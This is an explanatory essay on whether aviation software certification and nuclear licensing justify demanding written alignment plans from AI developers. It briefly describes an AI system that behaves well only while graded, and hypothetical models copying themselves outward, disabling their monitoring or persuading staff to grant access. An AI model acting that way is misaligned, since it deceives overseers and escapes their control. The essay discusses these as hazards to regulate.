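# Safety assurance before deployment in aviation, nuclear power and medicine as a precedent for demanding an AI alignment plan

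## The demand for an alignment plan and the appeal to regulated industries

Safety assurance before deployment requires a developer to show in writing why a hazardous product is safe enough to use. Aircraft manufacturers, nuclear plant builders and drug companies all work under such rules. Some people cite these industries as precedents and want companies trying to build artificial general intelligence to do something comparable. Others reply that regulators could ask for such evidence only because engineers already understood the products, and that nobody yet understands AI in that way.

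Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI with human-level cognitive abilities, and superintelligence means AI that exceeds them. Alignment is the task of getting such a system to pursue the aims its developers intend. This is hard partly because developers train the system by rewarding outputs that look good instead of programming the aims in directly, and a system that has adopted the intended aims can look identical in training to one that behaves well only when it is being graded. An alignment plan is a written account of how a developer intends to make a very capable AI system safe, including the plan's assumptions and the problems still unsolved.

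### The demand

In June 2022 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), published "AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities", which gives 43 reasons, most of them technical, to expect AGI to kill everyone by default. Its central premise is that developers must get alignment right on the first try at a dangerous level of capability, because a failure at that level would leave nobody alive to try again.

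In point 42, Yudkowsky argues that in worlds where humanity survives, people have a public plan that they wrote down decades before they needed it. In the actual world, he says, every candidate plan has gaping holes. In point 43, he adds that the key people in surviving worlds look for flaws in their own plans instead of leaving that job to critics. When someone there raises a lethal problem that might appear later, others respond with a solution or a reason why it should not arise, rather than shrugging and asking how anyone could be sure.

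Six months later the complaint became a request. Rob Bensinger (2022), in *A challenge for AGI organizations, and a challenge for readers*, wrote up a point that Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, both colleagues at MIRI, wanted to broadcast. OpenAI had just published its approach to alignment. Yudkowsky and Soares disagreed with the approach and praised the company for stating it, and they challenged Anthropic and DeepMind to do the same. (Both have since published statements, and Fortune (2025) covered a later DeepMind safety strategy.)

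A company's plan could branch wherever the company expected to resolve a crucial uncertainty later, and it could leave sensitive details vague. It only had to be much more concrete than an intention to build AGI and be conscientious once AGI arrived. Bensinger wrote that nobody should expect events to follow the plan. Writing one is useful because it makes a project put its crucial assumptions in one place, where people can spot inconsistencies and see what has to change when new information comes in.

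Asking for a plan is asking for much less than a solution, as OpenAI's own plan illustrates. The company proposed to train models on human feedback, then use models to help people evaluate other models, and eventually have models do alignment research. It conceded that the least capable model able to help with that research might already be too dangerous if it was not properly aligned. Conceding this doesn't solve the problem, but it lets outsiders see what the whole plan depends on. One reader who answered the challenge thought OpenAI should also have published predictions that could prove its assumptions false and set up a procedure for changing course if they did. This describes a useful plan better than anything in the challenge itself.

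Another reader asked what MIRI's plan was. Bensinger answered that MIRI had no plan for solving alignment, and that the duty to have one fell on organisations trying to build AGI, which MIRI was not. This division of labour is normal, since nobody expects the critics of a reactor to design one. But the admission is still awkward, because if the people most convinced that a plan is necessary could not write one they believed in, developers may not be able to either.

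### The reply from researchers who expect to iterate

Later in June 2022, Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who shares much of Yudkowsky's worry, answered "AGI Ruin" with *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (Christiano, 2022). He doubted that worlds where humanity survives have a plan in Yudkowsky's sense, and that Yudkowsky had an accurate picture of what successful plans look like. He agreed that developers must get alignment right on the first critical try, but disagreed more deeply about whether they could learn from earlier failures. He thought they could, since researchers can build toy models of misalignment and test methods on weaker systems, much as in ordinary research and development.

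Christiano's list of agreements, however, contains a good argument for planning. People usually solve technical problems by fixing failures, and a faulty product forces its maker to fix it. But companies can probably build valuable AI products without solving alignment, so the market will not force them to solve it until it is too late. Developers will therefore have to rely unusually heavily on careful reasoning for some of the highest-level questions. Christiano wrote that if the problem turns out to be severe and to emerge quickly, everyone would be much better off with a clearer plan further in advance, even though developers would still have to adapt it.

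Eight members of DeepMind's alignment team went through Yudkowsky's list point by point in August 2022, speaking for themselves and not for the company. *DeepMind alignment team opinions on AGI ruin arguments* (2022) lists point 42 among the four claims they disagreed with most. They thought a world could survive without the kind of plan they took Yudkowsky to mean. One of them said the answer depends on what "plan" means, because a plan already existed in one sense, but many surviving worlds would lack one in another. The team was split on point 43.

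Both replies came before the December challenge and don't work well as objections to it. Christiano and the DeepMind researchers were rejecting the idea that survival requires settling on a worked-out solution early. Someone who believes in iteration could still write a branching document that lists assumptions.

Events since then have favoured the iterative picture of AI development. In *Reevaluating AGI Ruin in 2026*, the pseudonymous writer lc (2026) found that four years of progress had matched Christiano's predictions better than Yudkowsky's. According to lc, the AI companies now mainly propose to keep AI safe through iterative deployment, which means keeping the step from one model to the next small, applying the best current methods at each step, and using the new model to improve them. But lc acknowledged that this might be unworkable and chose not to assess the closing points of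 the list, so the reappraisal does not change the need for a plan. Iterative deployment is also a plan of sorts. It assumes that each step stays small enough for the last model's safety methods to still work, and a company could write down that assumption and the evidence that would show it to be false.

### What regulators ask for

Safety assurance in the regulated industries centers on the assurance argument, a documented line of reasoning from evidence to the claim that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Suppose a homeowner wants to remove a wall that holds up the floor above. An engineer calculates the load, chooses a steel beam and writes down why the beam will hold. These notes are an assurance argument, and they become a safety case if the engineer sets them out as one explicit, structured document. Some regulators require a safety case, while others leave the argument implicit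 in their rules, so that a builder who follows an approved table of beam sizes never has to explain why the table works. Such a table is a means of compliance, a method the regulator has accepted in advance for satisfying a rule.

The building permit is a gate, a point at which work may not continue without permission. There may be a second gate after the beam is installed and before the family moves back in. If the inspector requires stronger evidence at the second gate than at the first, this is staged permission. The side with the burden of proof loses when safety is uncertain. If a calculation is doubtful, the wall stays up when the homeowner must show that removing it is safe, but comes down when the inspector must show that the floor above would collapse. The acceptance threshold is the level of risk, or the strength of evidence, at which the inspector signs, for example a beam that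 can carry twice the expected load.

An alignment plan of the December 2022 kind is less than an assurance argument. It explains, before work begins, how developers intend to find out what they need to know to make a system safe. MIRI had earlier set a far higher standard. In a comment under Yudkowsky (2022), *Six Dimensions of Operational Adequacy in AGI Projects*, Bensinger quoted a 2017 MIRI strategy summary that requires developers to be able to state and check every basic assumption behind their account of a system's alignment. This standard demands an assurance argument based on close to full understanding. People who argue about "a plan" often switch between the two demands, but a precedent that supports one may not support the other.

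### Who draws on these industries

The comparison with aviation and medicine comes mostly from policy research; the 2022 challenge did not make it. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) surveyed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Many of them concern early nuclear development, arms races or treaties. A newer group deals with domestic safety regulation, covering civil aviation, pharmaceuticals and finance as well as reactors. Within that group, Wasil, Clymer and colleagues (2024) proposed "affirmative safety", which puts the burden of proof on developers to show that their activities keep certain risks below thresholds set in advance. Others studied the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the Federal Aviation Administration as possible models for an AI regulator.

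Hatz calls these works quite optimistic about applying proven frameworks to AI. Some of the optimism may come from how Hatz chose them. The survey included only works that made an explicit recommendation for AI governance or for reducing AI risk, so a writer who thought the nuclear comparison taught nothing would probably have been left out. The surveyed researchers do list obstacles, including the opacity of AI models and disagreement about what "safe" would mean for them.

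Hatz also makes the fair point that an analogy between quite different technologies can be useful, because it supplies concepts and warnings and makes bold proposals easier to discuss. But this gives little support to an argument from precedent. Anyone who says that AI developers should submit safety evidence because drug companies do has to show that AI resembles drugs in whatever respect justifies the rule for drugs.

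Opponents of this demand also cite the same industries. Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, compared worrying about the alignment of superhuman AI to worrying about turbojet safety in 1920. In the remarks collected in *Yann LeCun on AGI and AI Safety*, he predicts that AI will become safe through repeated refinement, as cars and aircraft did. He says mistakes may hurt some people, as they did with aircraft, but will not wipe out humanity. LeCun thinks there is nothing concrete to debate until someone has a half-credible design. CoinGeek, a trade news site, reported a similar comparison about law, that regulating AI now would be like regulating jet airlines in the mid-1920s.

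Readers discussing *Transcript and Brief Response to Twitter Conversation*, which covers an exchange between LeCun and Yudkowsky, picked out LeCun's remark that at worst nobody will find a way to make such systems safe and "we won't deploy them". The remark takes for granted that somebody will hold an unsafe system back, which is the job of a pre-deployment safety gate. One commenter thought the real dispute was over how much warning there will be and how reliably a company such as Meta would stop.

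### Two readings of the precedents

A precedent could show that a demand is legitimate, meaning that a government may fairly impose it on a developer who objects. It could also show that developers can meet the demand, or that the demand reduces harm to people. A demand can have one of these properties without the others. A rule may be fair to impose but impossible to satisfy, in which case the product stays off the market. Developers may also satisfy a rule with paperwork that makes nobody safer.

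The argument for demanding a plan runs as follows.

1. In aviation, nuclear power and medicine, regulators make developers document why a product is safe enough before the public bears the risk, and they withhold permission when the evidence falls short.
2. They do this because the harm could be grave and the people exposed cannot check the product for themselves. How well anyone understands the technology affects what the document must contain, and does not decide whether regulators may ask for one.
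3. Very capable AI could do harm at least as grave, to people equally unable to check it.
4. Requirements of this kind have made products safer, at a cost that was worth paying.
5. Governments should therefore require AI developers to present an alignment plan before they expose the public to such a system.

The rival argument is the maturity reading, in which a mature technology is one with operating experience, tested models of how it fails, accepted means of compliance, and failures that people can survive and study.

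1. Developers in the three industries can satisfy their regulators because their technologies are mature.
2. Regulators imposed these demands only after the technologies had matured.
3. AGI is not mature.
4. A demand that no developer can meet either stops the work or fills shelves with documents that prove nothing.
5. The precedents therefore support demanding assurance from AI developers only once the technology is mature.

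The two arguments disagree most directly about history. If regulators demanded written assurance while engineers were still unsure how the machines failed, the maturity reading loses its second premise, although those early documents may have been poor. Its third premise is hard to judge because Christiano's experiments on weaker systems produce failures that people can survive and study, but people could not do that with the failure Yudkowsky fears most. The premise that an impossible demand stops the work is an objection only for someone who wants the work to continue. Yudkowsky would see stopping the work as the rule's purpose.

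## Aviation software: a plan first, evidence at the end

Airliners have depended on software since the 1980s, and certification of that software begins with a written plan. This makes aviation software the closest precedent for asking AI developers for a plan before they have evidence. The process follows DO-178C, a 2011 guidance document from the American standards body RTCA and its European counterpart, EUROCAE. The guidance first appeared in 1982 and was completely rewritten in 1992.

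DO-178C is a means of compliance and has no legal force of its own. The FAA accepts it in *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017) as one way to satisfy the US airworthiness rules, "but not the only means". A company that chooses this route must follow it in all applicable respects. Under EASA's *AMC 20-115D* (2017), the European counterpart, a company may propose another method if it ensures an equivalent level of software safety and the regulator approves it.

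### From hazards to software levels

Certification starts with the aircraft and reaches the software later. Engineers list what the aircraft must do, such as slow down after landing, and work out what would happen if each function failed or operated at the wrong moment. In industry practice, they do this hazard analysis before developing the system, according to *DO-178C Certification*, a guide from TASKING, a company that sells software tools.

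The engineers then sort the failures into five classes by severity. *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software*, lecture slides by Rushby, a computer scientist at SRI International, defines catastrophic failures as those that could prevent continued safe flight and landing. Each piece of software is assigned a level based on the worst failure it could contribute to, and the level determines how many objectives the developer must meet. An objective is a result to demonstrate, for example that the software's requirements comply with those of the larger system.

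| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives | Objectives that need an independent check |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 71 | 30 |
| B | Hazardous: a few people may die or suffer serious injury | 69 | 18 |
| C | Major: much smaller safety margins, possible injuries | 62 | 5 |
| D | Minor: slightly smaller safety margins, inconvenience | 26 | 2 |
| E | No effect on safety | 0 | 0 |

The number of objectives rises most between levels D and C, where developers must start documenting the software's internal design and testing against it. From C to A the list grows by only nine objectives, but the number that someone other than the author must check rises from five to 30, so much of the extra assurance at level A comes from independent checking.

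### The plan, the reviews and the summary

The developer first submits the Plan for Software Aspects of Certification to the regulator. It describes what the software does in the aircraft, the software's level and the hazard analysis behind it, the methods the developer will use, and the records they will produce. The developer must also disclose anything unusual, such as reused code or a method outside DO-178C. Four separate, more detailed plans cover development, verification, quality assurance and configuration management (tracking the exact version of every file in the product).

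These plans commit a company to certain methods, but they contain no test results because there is nothing yet to test. The company may start coding before the regulator agrees to the plan, though it risks having to redo the work. Airlines may not carry passengers with the software until the regulator certifies the aircraft or equipment at the end of the process. Test pilots will have flown with the software long before that.

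Between the plan and final approval, FAA engineers, or private engineers authorized to act for the agency, usually review the project four times. The first review covers the plans. The second takes place when perhaps half of the design and code exists, and the reviewers trace individual requirements into the code to check whether the developer is following the plans. In the third they do the same with the tests, and in the fourth they examine the finished product and its remaining problems. After a bad review, the developer gets a list of things to fix but is not legally required to stop work.

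At the end of the process, the developer writes the Software Accomplishment Summary, explaining any departures from the plan, listing the known faults that remain and why each is acceptable, and declaring that the software complies. The evidence is in other records, mainly the test cases, the verification results and the trace data that link each requirement to its code and tests.

The two documents are useful to the argument about AI as a pair, because a company that only has to write a plan can forget it. When Bensinger challenged the AI companies to publish plans, he wrote that nobody should expect events to follow them. Aviation regulators don't expect that either, but an aircraft developer knows from the start that it will have to explain every departure from its plan.

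The comparison is weaker when it comes to what the plans contain. Aircraft software plans rely mostly on methods that regulators have accepted for decades. Alignment has no comparable set of accepted methods, so an entire alignment plan would fall under the section that aircraft plans use for unusual methods.

### Four tests out of eight

Under one of the accepted methods, developers write tests from the requirements and measure how much of the code those tests exercise. At Level C, the tests must run every statement. At Level B, they must also make every decision in the code come out both true and false. Level A requires modified condition/decision coverage, which means the tests must show that each condition inside a decision can change the outcome on its own.

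Ground spoilers are panels that rise from the wings after touchdown and press the aircraft on to its wheels. They must stay shut in the air, so the software has to detect whether the aircraft has landed. Roughly speaking, the spoilers on the Airbus A320 of the early 1990s could open if the left landing gear carried enough weight (A) and so did the right (B), or if the wheels were spinning fast (C). The decision is "(A and B) or C". Three conditions allow eight combinations of inputs, and four tests are enough.

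| Test | A: weight on left gear | B: weight on right gear | C: wheels spinning | Spoilers may open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | true | true | false | yes |
| 2 | false | true | false | no |
| 3 | true | false | false | no |
| 4 | true | false | true | yes |

Tests 1 and 2 differ only in A, and the outcome changes, so A matters. Tests 1 and 3 show the same for B, and tests 3 and 4 for C. The number of tests avoided grows quickly with the number of conditions. A decision with ten independent conditions has 1,024 possible inputs and may need only 11 tests.

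Tests 1 and 2 alone would satisfy Level B, since the decision is true in one and false in the other. If a programmer forgot the right landing gear and wrote "A or C", the code would pass both tests, and test 3 would expose the mistake. But if the programmer misplaced the brackets and wrote "A and (B or C)", the code would pass all four tests, which would meet the Level A criterion for the wrong code too. Only a test with A false and C true can distinguish the two versions. Full coverage is good evidence that people looked everywhere in the code, but the code can still be wrong.

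### Correct code, wrong requirements

On 14 September 1993 a Lufthansa A320 landed on a wet runway in Warsaw. Its right landing gear touched down about nine seconds before its left, and in between the wheels skidded on the water without spinning up. These are the conditions of test 2 in the table. The software kept the spoilers shut, as its requirements specified, so a tester would have marked the result as a pass. The aircraft ran off the end of the runway, and two people died.

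A developer could follow DO-178C perfectly and still produce this accident. Holloway and Graydon (2018) point out in *Explicate ’78*, a NASA study for the FAA, that following the guidance may establish only that the software correctly implements bad requirements. Getting the requirements right is part of the separate safety assessment of the aircraft. Software developers report any requirements they add so that the safety engineers can assess those too.

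Unsafe requirements seem to cause most computer-related incidents on commercial aircraft. In the majority of the incidents in Peter Ladkin's compendium, the software did what its requirements specified, but the requirements were unsafe in a circumstance nobody had foreseen. Very few incidents happened because the software failed to meet its requirements.

DO-178C also gives no probability that the software will fail. For hardware, engineers can combine the failure rates of pumps and sensors into a rate for the whole system and compare it with a target, which for catastrophic failures is about one per billion flight hours. Software fails when some combination of inputs triggers an existing mistake, not because it wears out, and it may fail every time that combination occurs. Engineers are therefore not allowed to use a software level as a failure rate in their calculations. The acceptance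 threshold for aircraft software is a required strength of evidence rather than a level of risk.

This weakens one objection to demanding assurance from AI developers, which is that nobody could calculate the probability that a model is misaligned. Regulators have approved flight-control software for decades without a comparable number. However, they trust a set of objectives in place of that number, and their reasons for doing so are surprisingly hard to find.

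### Why the standard seems to work

Holloway and Graydon wrote out the argument implicit in DO-178C as an assurance case. They kept to the standard's wording wherever they could and refused to guess at reasons it did not contain. At Level D, the claim that the software is acceptably safe rests on two premises. The first is that the software's high-level requirements satisfactorily refine what the wider system needs from it, and the second is that the finished code satisfies those requirements. Each premise has its own supporting argument, which ends in records such as test results. To establish the first premise, a developer shows that the high-level requirements are accurate and consistent, comply with the system's requirements, and trace back to them.

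The reasoning that should connect the premises to the conclusions was missing. Neither DO-178C nor its companion document explains why the things an applicant must show at Level D are enough, or why Level C adds others. In many places Holloway and Graydon could write only that meeting the objectives is sufficient. The committee that wrote DO-178C tried to produce a full rationale. Its members agreed that nearly all the objectives were necessary, but they agreed little on why, and even less on why an objective belonged at one level rather than another. Holloway and Graydon suspect that this is partly why some assessors ask applicants for more than others do.

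They still found the main arguments generally adequate, provided that a sound safety assessment supports them. They could not judge the supporting arguments in general, because so much depends on each project's records, and they saw some merit in the FAA's practice of approving software only as part of a specific product. Holloway (2015), in *Software Evidence in the Aviation Domain*, had already warned of "grave dangers" in emphasising evidence over argument. Someone who collects test results without an argument cannot tell which missing result would matter.

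Rushby wrote in *Explaining Software Certification* that software certification "seems to work", at least where public data exist, and asked why. Software had caused no major calamity in passenger aircraft, trains or nuclear power, though medical devices had perhaps done less well. (This was before the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, in which the software also did what its requirements specified.) He thought people should find out how and why certification works before changing it or extending it to other fields.

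One explanation is mundane. The objectives come from experience, and engineers carry them out diligently. Another, which he developed with Bev Littlewood and other researchers at City University in London, concerns what careful development can establish. Let *p* be the probability that the software has no faults at all, and *q* the probability that faulty software fails on any one flight. The probability of *n* flights without a failure is then

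*p* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*)^*n*

As the number of flights grows, the second term shrinks towards zero, but the total never drops below *p*. If careful development justifies 95% confidence that the software is free of faults, then there is at least a 95% chance that it will never fail. A standard without failure rates could therefore support a claim about very rare failures. But nobody has measured *p* for certified software, and a fault here means a departure from the requirements, so the formula doesn't cover accidents like the one in Warsaw.

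There is also little evidence that the higher levels produce better code. Andy German compared the results of static analysis (automated inspection of code without running it) and found no significant difference in anomaly rates between Level A and Level B. Anomalies are only a rough proxy for danger in flight, so this doesn't show that the extra work is useless. Graydon and Holloway, in *Planning the Unplanned Experiment*, concluded that people know little about whether standards for safety-critical software work, or even what "work" means here.

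Both sides of the argument about AI can use this history. Regulators did not wait for an agreed theory of why the objectives produce safe software, which counts against the idea that full understanding has to come first. But they relied on experience instead, and AI developers have much less relevant experience. In 2007 Rushby wrote that prescribed methods work well in fields that are stable or change slowly, but are less suited to novel problems. He contrasted them with goal-based certification, in which the applicant develops an assurance case. Regulators use this approach for air traffic management and UK aircraft. The novelty of AI is a good reason not to give developers a checklist like DO-178C, but a much weaker reason to excuse them from arguing that their systems are safe.

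### Cheaper proofs

Formal verification is the most rigorous way to show that code meets its requirements, but it used to be too expensive for almost everyone. Someone writes the requirement as a mathematical statement and proves that the program satisfies it on every permitted input, while a computer checks each step of the proof. In 2011, a supplement to the aviation software standard DO-178C set out how developers can use formal methods as evidence. But verifying seL4, a small operating system kernel, took about 20 person-years.

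In *Prediction*, Kleppmann (2025) expected language models to change the economics of formal verification, because their fabrications do no harm when a small, trusted checker rejects every invalid proof and the model has to try again. Less than a year later, Anthropic and Theorem, a formal methods company, used Anthropic's model Claude to prove security properties of 123 open-source software libraries, and published the work as *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026).

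They began with existing fuzz tests, which are small programs that feed a library many strange inputs to try to make it crash. A fuzz test covers only the inputs that someone has tried, but Claude proved the expected outcome for all inputs up to a size limit. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that, for 239 entry points into the libraries, no input under 64 megabytes can cause a crash, a memory-safety error or a failed assertion (a check that programmers write into their code). Claude also patched bugs it found along the way. The project took a few weeks. *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026) reports an average of about 1.5 million lines of output per library. Nobody needs to read them, because the core of the Rocq proof checker verified every line.

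Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, considers the technique mainstream after the past year's progress, but warns that people mean very different things when they call a system "formally verified". The October proofs, for instance, apply to a model of single-threaded programs running on a RISC-V processor, with a mathematical description of Linux and a fixed memory budget. A real machine may behave differently. Engineers can narrow this gap. A week later, Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, presented a proof covering the whole execution of a program on x86, a type of processor that is harder to model and far more common. Both projects prove properties of the compiled program, so their proofs don't depend on the compiler being free of bugs.

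Errors can also remain in the parts that nobody proved. According to kirancodes.me, ten AI agents working autonomously built and proved a version of zlib, a compression library. An AI-assisted test then ran it 105 million times. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (jmason.ie, 2026) reports that the test found no memory errors in the application code. That is an impressive result for the proved code, but the test also found two bugs in parts the proofs did not cover. One was in the runtime, the supporting code that the program needs to run.

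The specification is a harder problem. Claude could prove that a library doesn't crash without anyone working out what the library is for, because everyone wants that of every program. But a compression library that returned the wrong file without crashing would meet the same specification. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) covers mistakes of this kind, defining logic bugs as software behavior that conflicts with the implicit rules for how the software should work. These bugs rarely trigger the failures that automated tools detect. Anthropic tried four ways of finding them with language models, and the simplest worked best, so AI can help here too. But the model has to infer unwritten rules, and it can get them wrong.

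Tolmach and Klaus (2026), who work for a verification company, argue in *The proof is in the spec* that as proofs become easier to produce, the bottleneck moves to specification, modelling and the choice of assumptions. Wayne (2026) says more bluntly in *What TLA+ can and can't check* that nobody can verify a property without first having one. For aircraft, this means that easier proofs mostly help developers show that code meets its requirements, which they were already doing well. The incidents in Ladkin's compendium came mainly from the requirements themselves.

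### Systems without a complete specification

DO-178C relies on tracing each piece of code and each test back through written requirements to the needs of the aircraft. The developers of a language model train billions of numerical weights, and nobody can trace an individual weight to a requirement. Measuring code coverage is also uninformative, because a neural network does much the same arithmetic whatever the input, and a handful of tests would exercise nearly all of the code. Regulators face the same difficulty with machine learning in aircraft. Rushby's formula provides no guarantee either, because developers know that their models have faults, so *p* is close to zero.

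The most important requirement, that an AI system pursue the aims its developers intend, is also the hardest to write. Nobody can state it precisely enough for a proof checker, or even a panel of people, to mark every output right or wrong.

Aircraft software doesn't have a provably complete specification. Holloway and Graydon found no objective that directly requires developers to show that their requirements are complete. Regulators tolerate this partly because engineers list the failures they cannot accept in a hazard assessment, which they can do without describing everything the aircraft should do in every situation. Aviation practice therefore gives only partial support to someone who concludes from the maturity reading that assurance must wait until a specification exists.

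AI developers could make a similar list. A company can declare that its model must never copy itself to outside computers or switch off its own monitoring. It can also prove properties of the ordinary software that controls the model's access to files and networks, and the October project suggests that such proofs are becoming affordable. These proofs would not rule out the model persuading an employee to grant it access. Aircraft engineers build their list from a known set of functions, but the uses of a general-purpose model are open-ended, so an AI developer would have to admit that its list is incomplete.

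Under the European rule on alternative methods, an aircraft company that departs from DO-178C has to ensure an equivalent level of software safety, which the regulator can judge by comparison with what DO-178C would have delivered. AI has no accepted method to use for such a comparison, so the first developer to submit an alignment plan would have to propose the standard of evidence as well as the evidence, and the regulator would have to judge both.

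## Nuclear licensing: permission to build while safety questions are open

Nuclear regulators have long dealt with developers who must propose part of the safety standard as well as the evidence that they meet it. When TerraPower, an American reactor company, applied to build a sodium-cooled plant at Kemmerer, Wyoming, it wrote its own principal design criteria, because the usual ones assume a reactor cooled by ordinary water. The company got permission to build in March 2026, with some safety questions still open. American regulators have issued construction permits on this basis since the 1950s, and the Supreme Court upheld the practice in 1961 in a case about another sodium-cooled reactor, near Detroit.

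### Two permissions and two reports

Under the traditional American process, a company needs a construction permit to build a power reactor and later an operating licence to run it. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which took over nuclear safety regulation from the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) in 1975, grants both. The company submits a preliminary safety analysis report with the first application and a final one with the second.

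The preliminary report describes the site, including its geology, weather and the number of people nearby. It also describes the plant's design and the systems that protect the public, such as the rods that stop the chain reaction, the emergency cooling and the containment building. It then analyzes design-basis accidents, which the plant must withstand without exposing anyone outside to more than a fixed dose of radiation. Morgan Lewis' *NRC Launches Fresh Licensing Framework for New Reactors* (2026), a law firm's summary of the newest rules, gives the limit as 25 rem over two hours, compared with the five rem that American nuclear workers may receive in a year.

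A probabilistic risk assessment covers a wider range of accidents and estimates how often each would happen and how much harm it would do. Suppose a reactor loses its main pumps once in ten years, the backup pumps then fail to start one time in a hundred, and natural circulation then fails to cool the core one time in a thousand. The expected frequency of the whole sequence is

0.1 × 0.01 × 0.001 = 0.000001 per year

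or once in a million years of operation. The sum is right only if each figure takes account of what has already gone wrong. An earthquake that stops the main pumps may well damage the backup too, so much of the work consists of looking for shared causes. At Kemmerer the engineers used the assessment to shape the design. They worked out how the plant would respond to each accident, saw how much safety margin was left, and revised the design where the margin was thin.

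The final report covers the plant as built. Most of the questions are the same as before, but the company must now answer them with finished drawings and test results. The American system therefore grants permission in stages.

British operators do similar analysis but present it in a safety case, which has to show that they have reduced the risks as low as reasonably practicable. An American applicant mostly shows that the plant satisfies the NRC's rules, which leave some of the safety argument implicit. The British regulator can also set hold points during construction and commissioning, where work stops until the regulator agrees to the next step.

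### The four findings

Under section 50.35 of Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations (10 CFR 50.35), as reproduced by FindLaw, the NRC may grant a company a construction permit on incomplete information if the agency makes four findings.

1. The applicant has described the proposed design, including the main engineering criteria and the major features that protect the public.
2. The applicant will supply the missing information in the final report, and that information can reasonably wait until then.
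3. The applicant has described any safety features that still need research, and will carry out a research programme "reasonably designed to resolve any safety questions" about them.
4. There is reasonable assurance that the applicant will resolve those questions by the latest date it has given for finishing construction, and that it can build and run the plant at that site without undue risk to the public.

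The third finding is the closest thing in nuclear law to the alignment plan that Bensinger asked for in 2022. A reactor company can admit in its application that it does not know whether a safety feature will work, but it has to name the feature and explain how it intends to find out.

But the company can't get a permit just by candidly listing the open safety questions. The NRC must also expect the research to succeed on time. Bensinger's challenge had no such requirement, so a company could have met it with a plan that everyone thought would probably fail.

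A construction permit authorizes only construction and doesn't commit the NRC to any design feature unless the company requested and received approval for it. To operate the plant, the company has to submit the final report, and the NRC has to find reasonable assurance that running the finished design will not endanger the public. The company bears the burden of proof at both stages. The acceptance threshold is higher for operation, although the regulation attaches no probability to "reasonable assurance" at either stage.

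The NRC recently kept the research clause when it could have dropped it. In March 2026 the NRC (2026) announced Part 53, its first new set of rules for licensing reactors since 1989. Part 53 is optional, and the NRC wrote it largely for advanced designs that fit badly into rules made for water-cooled reactors. It took effect on 29 April. Companies that use it can assess the hazards of their own design instead of following the old general design criteria. Yet section 53.1333 of the Code of Federal Regulations, *Issuance of construction permits*, repeats the research clause almost word for word, along with the deadline and the requirement of reasonable assurance. The government is in a hurry to build reactors and evidently found the clause useful. In July the NRC proposed a broader overhaul, under which, Power Magazine reports, it would still base its formal safety findings on reasonable assurance.

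### An open question at Kemmerer

The NRC's *Memorandum and Order* (2026) on Kemmerer shows how the clause works in practice. The order authorized the first permit under the traditional rules in over 50 years for a commercial power reactor not cooled by ordinary water.

At Kemmerer, liquid sodium will carry heat from the reactor to heat exchangers, where it will warm molten salt that stores the energy until the plant needs to make steam. If a wall inside an exchanger fails, the sodium and salt may react, and the NRC counts this among the greatest uncertainties about the plant's hazards. The company intends to design the exchangers so that the reaction cannot happen, or to show that any credible failure would mix only a negligible amount of sodium and salt. It still needs research to support either claim. The NRC granted the permit on condition that the company reports on this research every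 year, partly so that inspectors know what to focus on during construction.

The NRC staff's draft evaluation, *Research and Development*, explains that an applicant must provide a schedule showing that it will settle its safety questions by the end of construction, which the company expects to finish by 28 February 2031. For an unusual design like this one, the company must later demonstrate each safety feature through analysis, tests, operating experience or a combination of these. According to Utility Dive, the staff acknowledged "some remaining areas of uncertainty" but considered them acceptable because the regulations expect a preliminary design at this stage.

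The engineers at Kemmerer can name the component, the reaction that worries them, the two results that would satisfy the regulator, and roughly when they need one of those results. A regulator can easily permit construction while a question this specific is still open. The open questions about the reactor near Detroit were less clearly defined.

### The breeder reactor at Lagoona Beach

In the mid-1950s the AEC both regulated and promoted nuclear power. Walker Cisler, president of the utility Detroit Edison, organized a group of firms into the Power Reactor Development Company to build a 100-megawatt fast breeder reactor at Lagoona Beach, Michigan. The site was on Lake Erie, roughly 30 miles from both Detroit and Toledo. The company named the reactor after the physicist Enrico Fermi, and it later became known as Fermi 1.

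Most reactors use water to slow down their neutrons. A fast reactor does not slow them down, and a breeder uses the spare ones to turn a common form of uranium into plutonium, which is also a fuel. The Detroit reactor would make about 1.2 times as much fuel as it consumed. Its coolant would be liquid sodium, which can burn or explode if it touches air or water.

Hardly anyone had experience with breeder reactors. *Controlling the Atom* (Mazuzan and Walker, 1984), a history of early American nuclear regulation, describes an accident at EBR-I, the AEC's small experimental breeder in Idaho. A reactor should become less reactive as it heats up, which makes it partly self-correcting, but under some conditions EBR-I became more reactive. On 29 November 1955, researchers there ran a deliberately risky test, raising the power while cutting the flow of coolant. When the chief scientist called for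 a shutdown, the operator misunderstood and used a slow shutdown mechanism instead of the fast one. Part of the core melted in an incident that lasted two seconds. Later analysis attributed the accident to fuel rods that bent in the heat, but in the first half of 1956 nobody had clearly established the cause.

Cisler's company applied for its permit that January. In March one of its physicists described three hypothetical accidents to members of the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, the AEC's panel of outside experts. He had calculated that the first would release as much energy as five tons of TNT, but he had no figures yet for the other two.

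On 6 June 1956 the committee reported that it knew of no facts or calculations showing that the reactor would be unsafe at Lagoona Beach, but that it had too little information to give assurance that the company could run it there without danger to the public. The committee wanted much more research, including experience with EBR-II, a larger experimental breeder that the AEC had not yet built. It found it "impossible to say" whether the answers would arrive in time, even if the AEC stepped up its own programme. The Supreme Court later called this report "at best noncommittal".

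Harvey Brooks, a Harvard physicist who led the committee's work on fast reactors, told AEC staff that the members' confidence on this last point ranged from about 95%, his own figure, to as low as 50%. He expected experiments to settle the questions people had already asked, but he was more worried that nobody had built a prototype. New technologies always bring surprises, he wrote, and many of them are "matters of apparently trivial detail" that can seriously affect safety.

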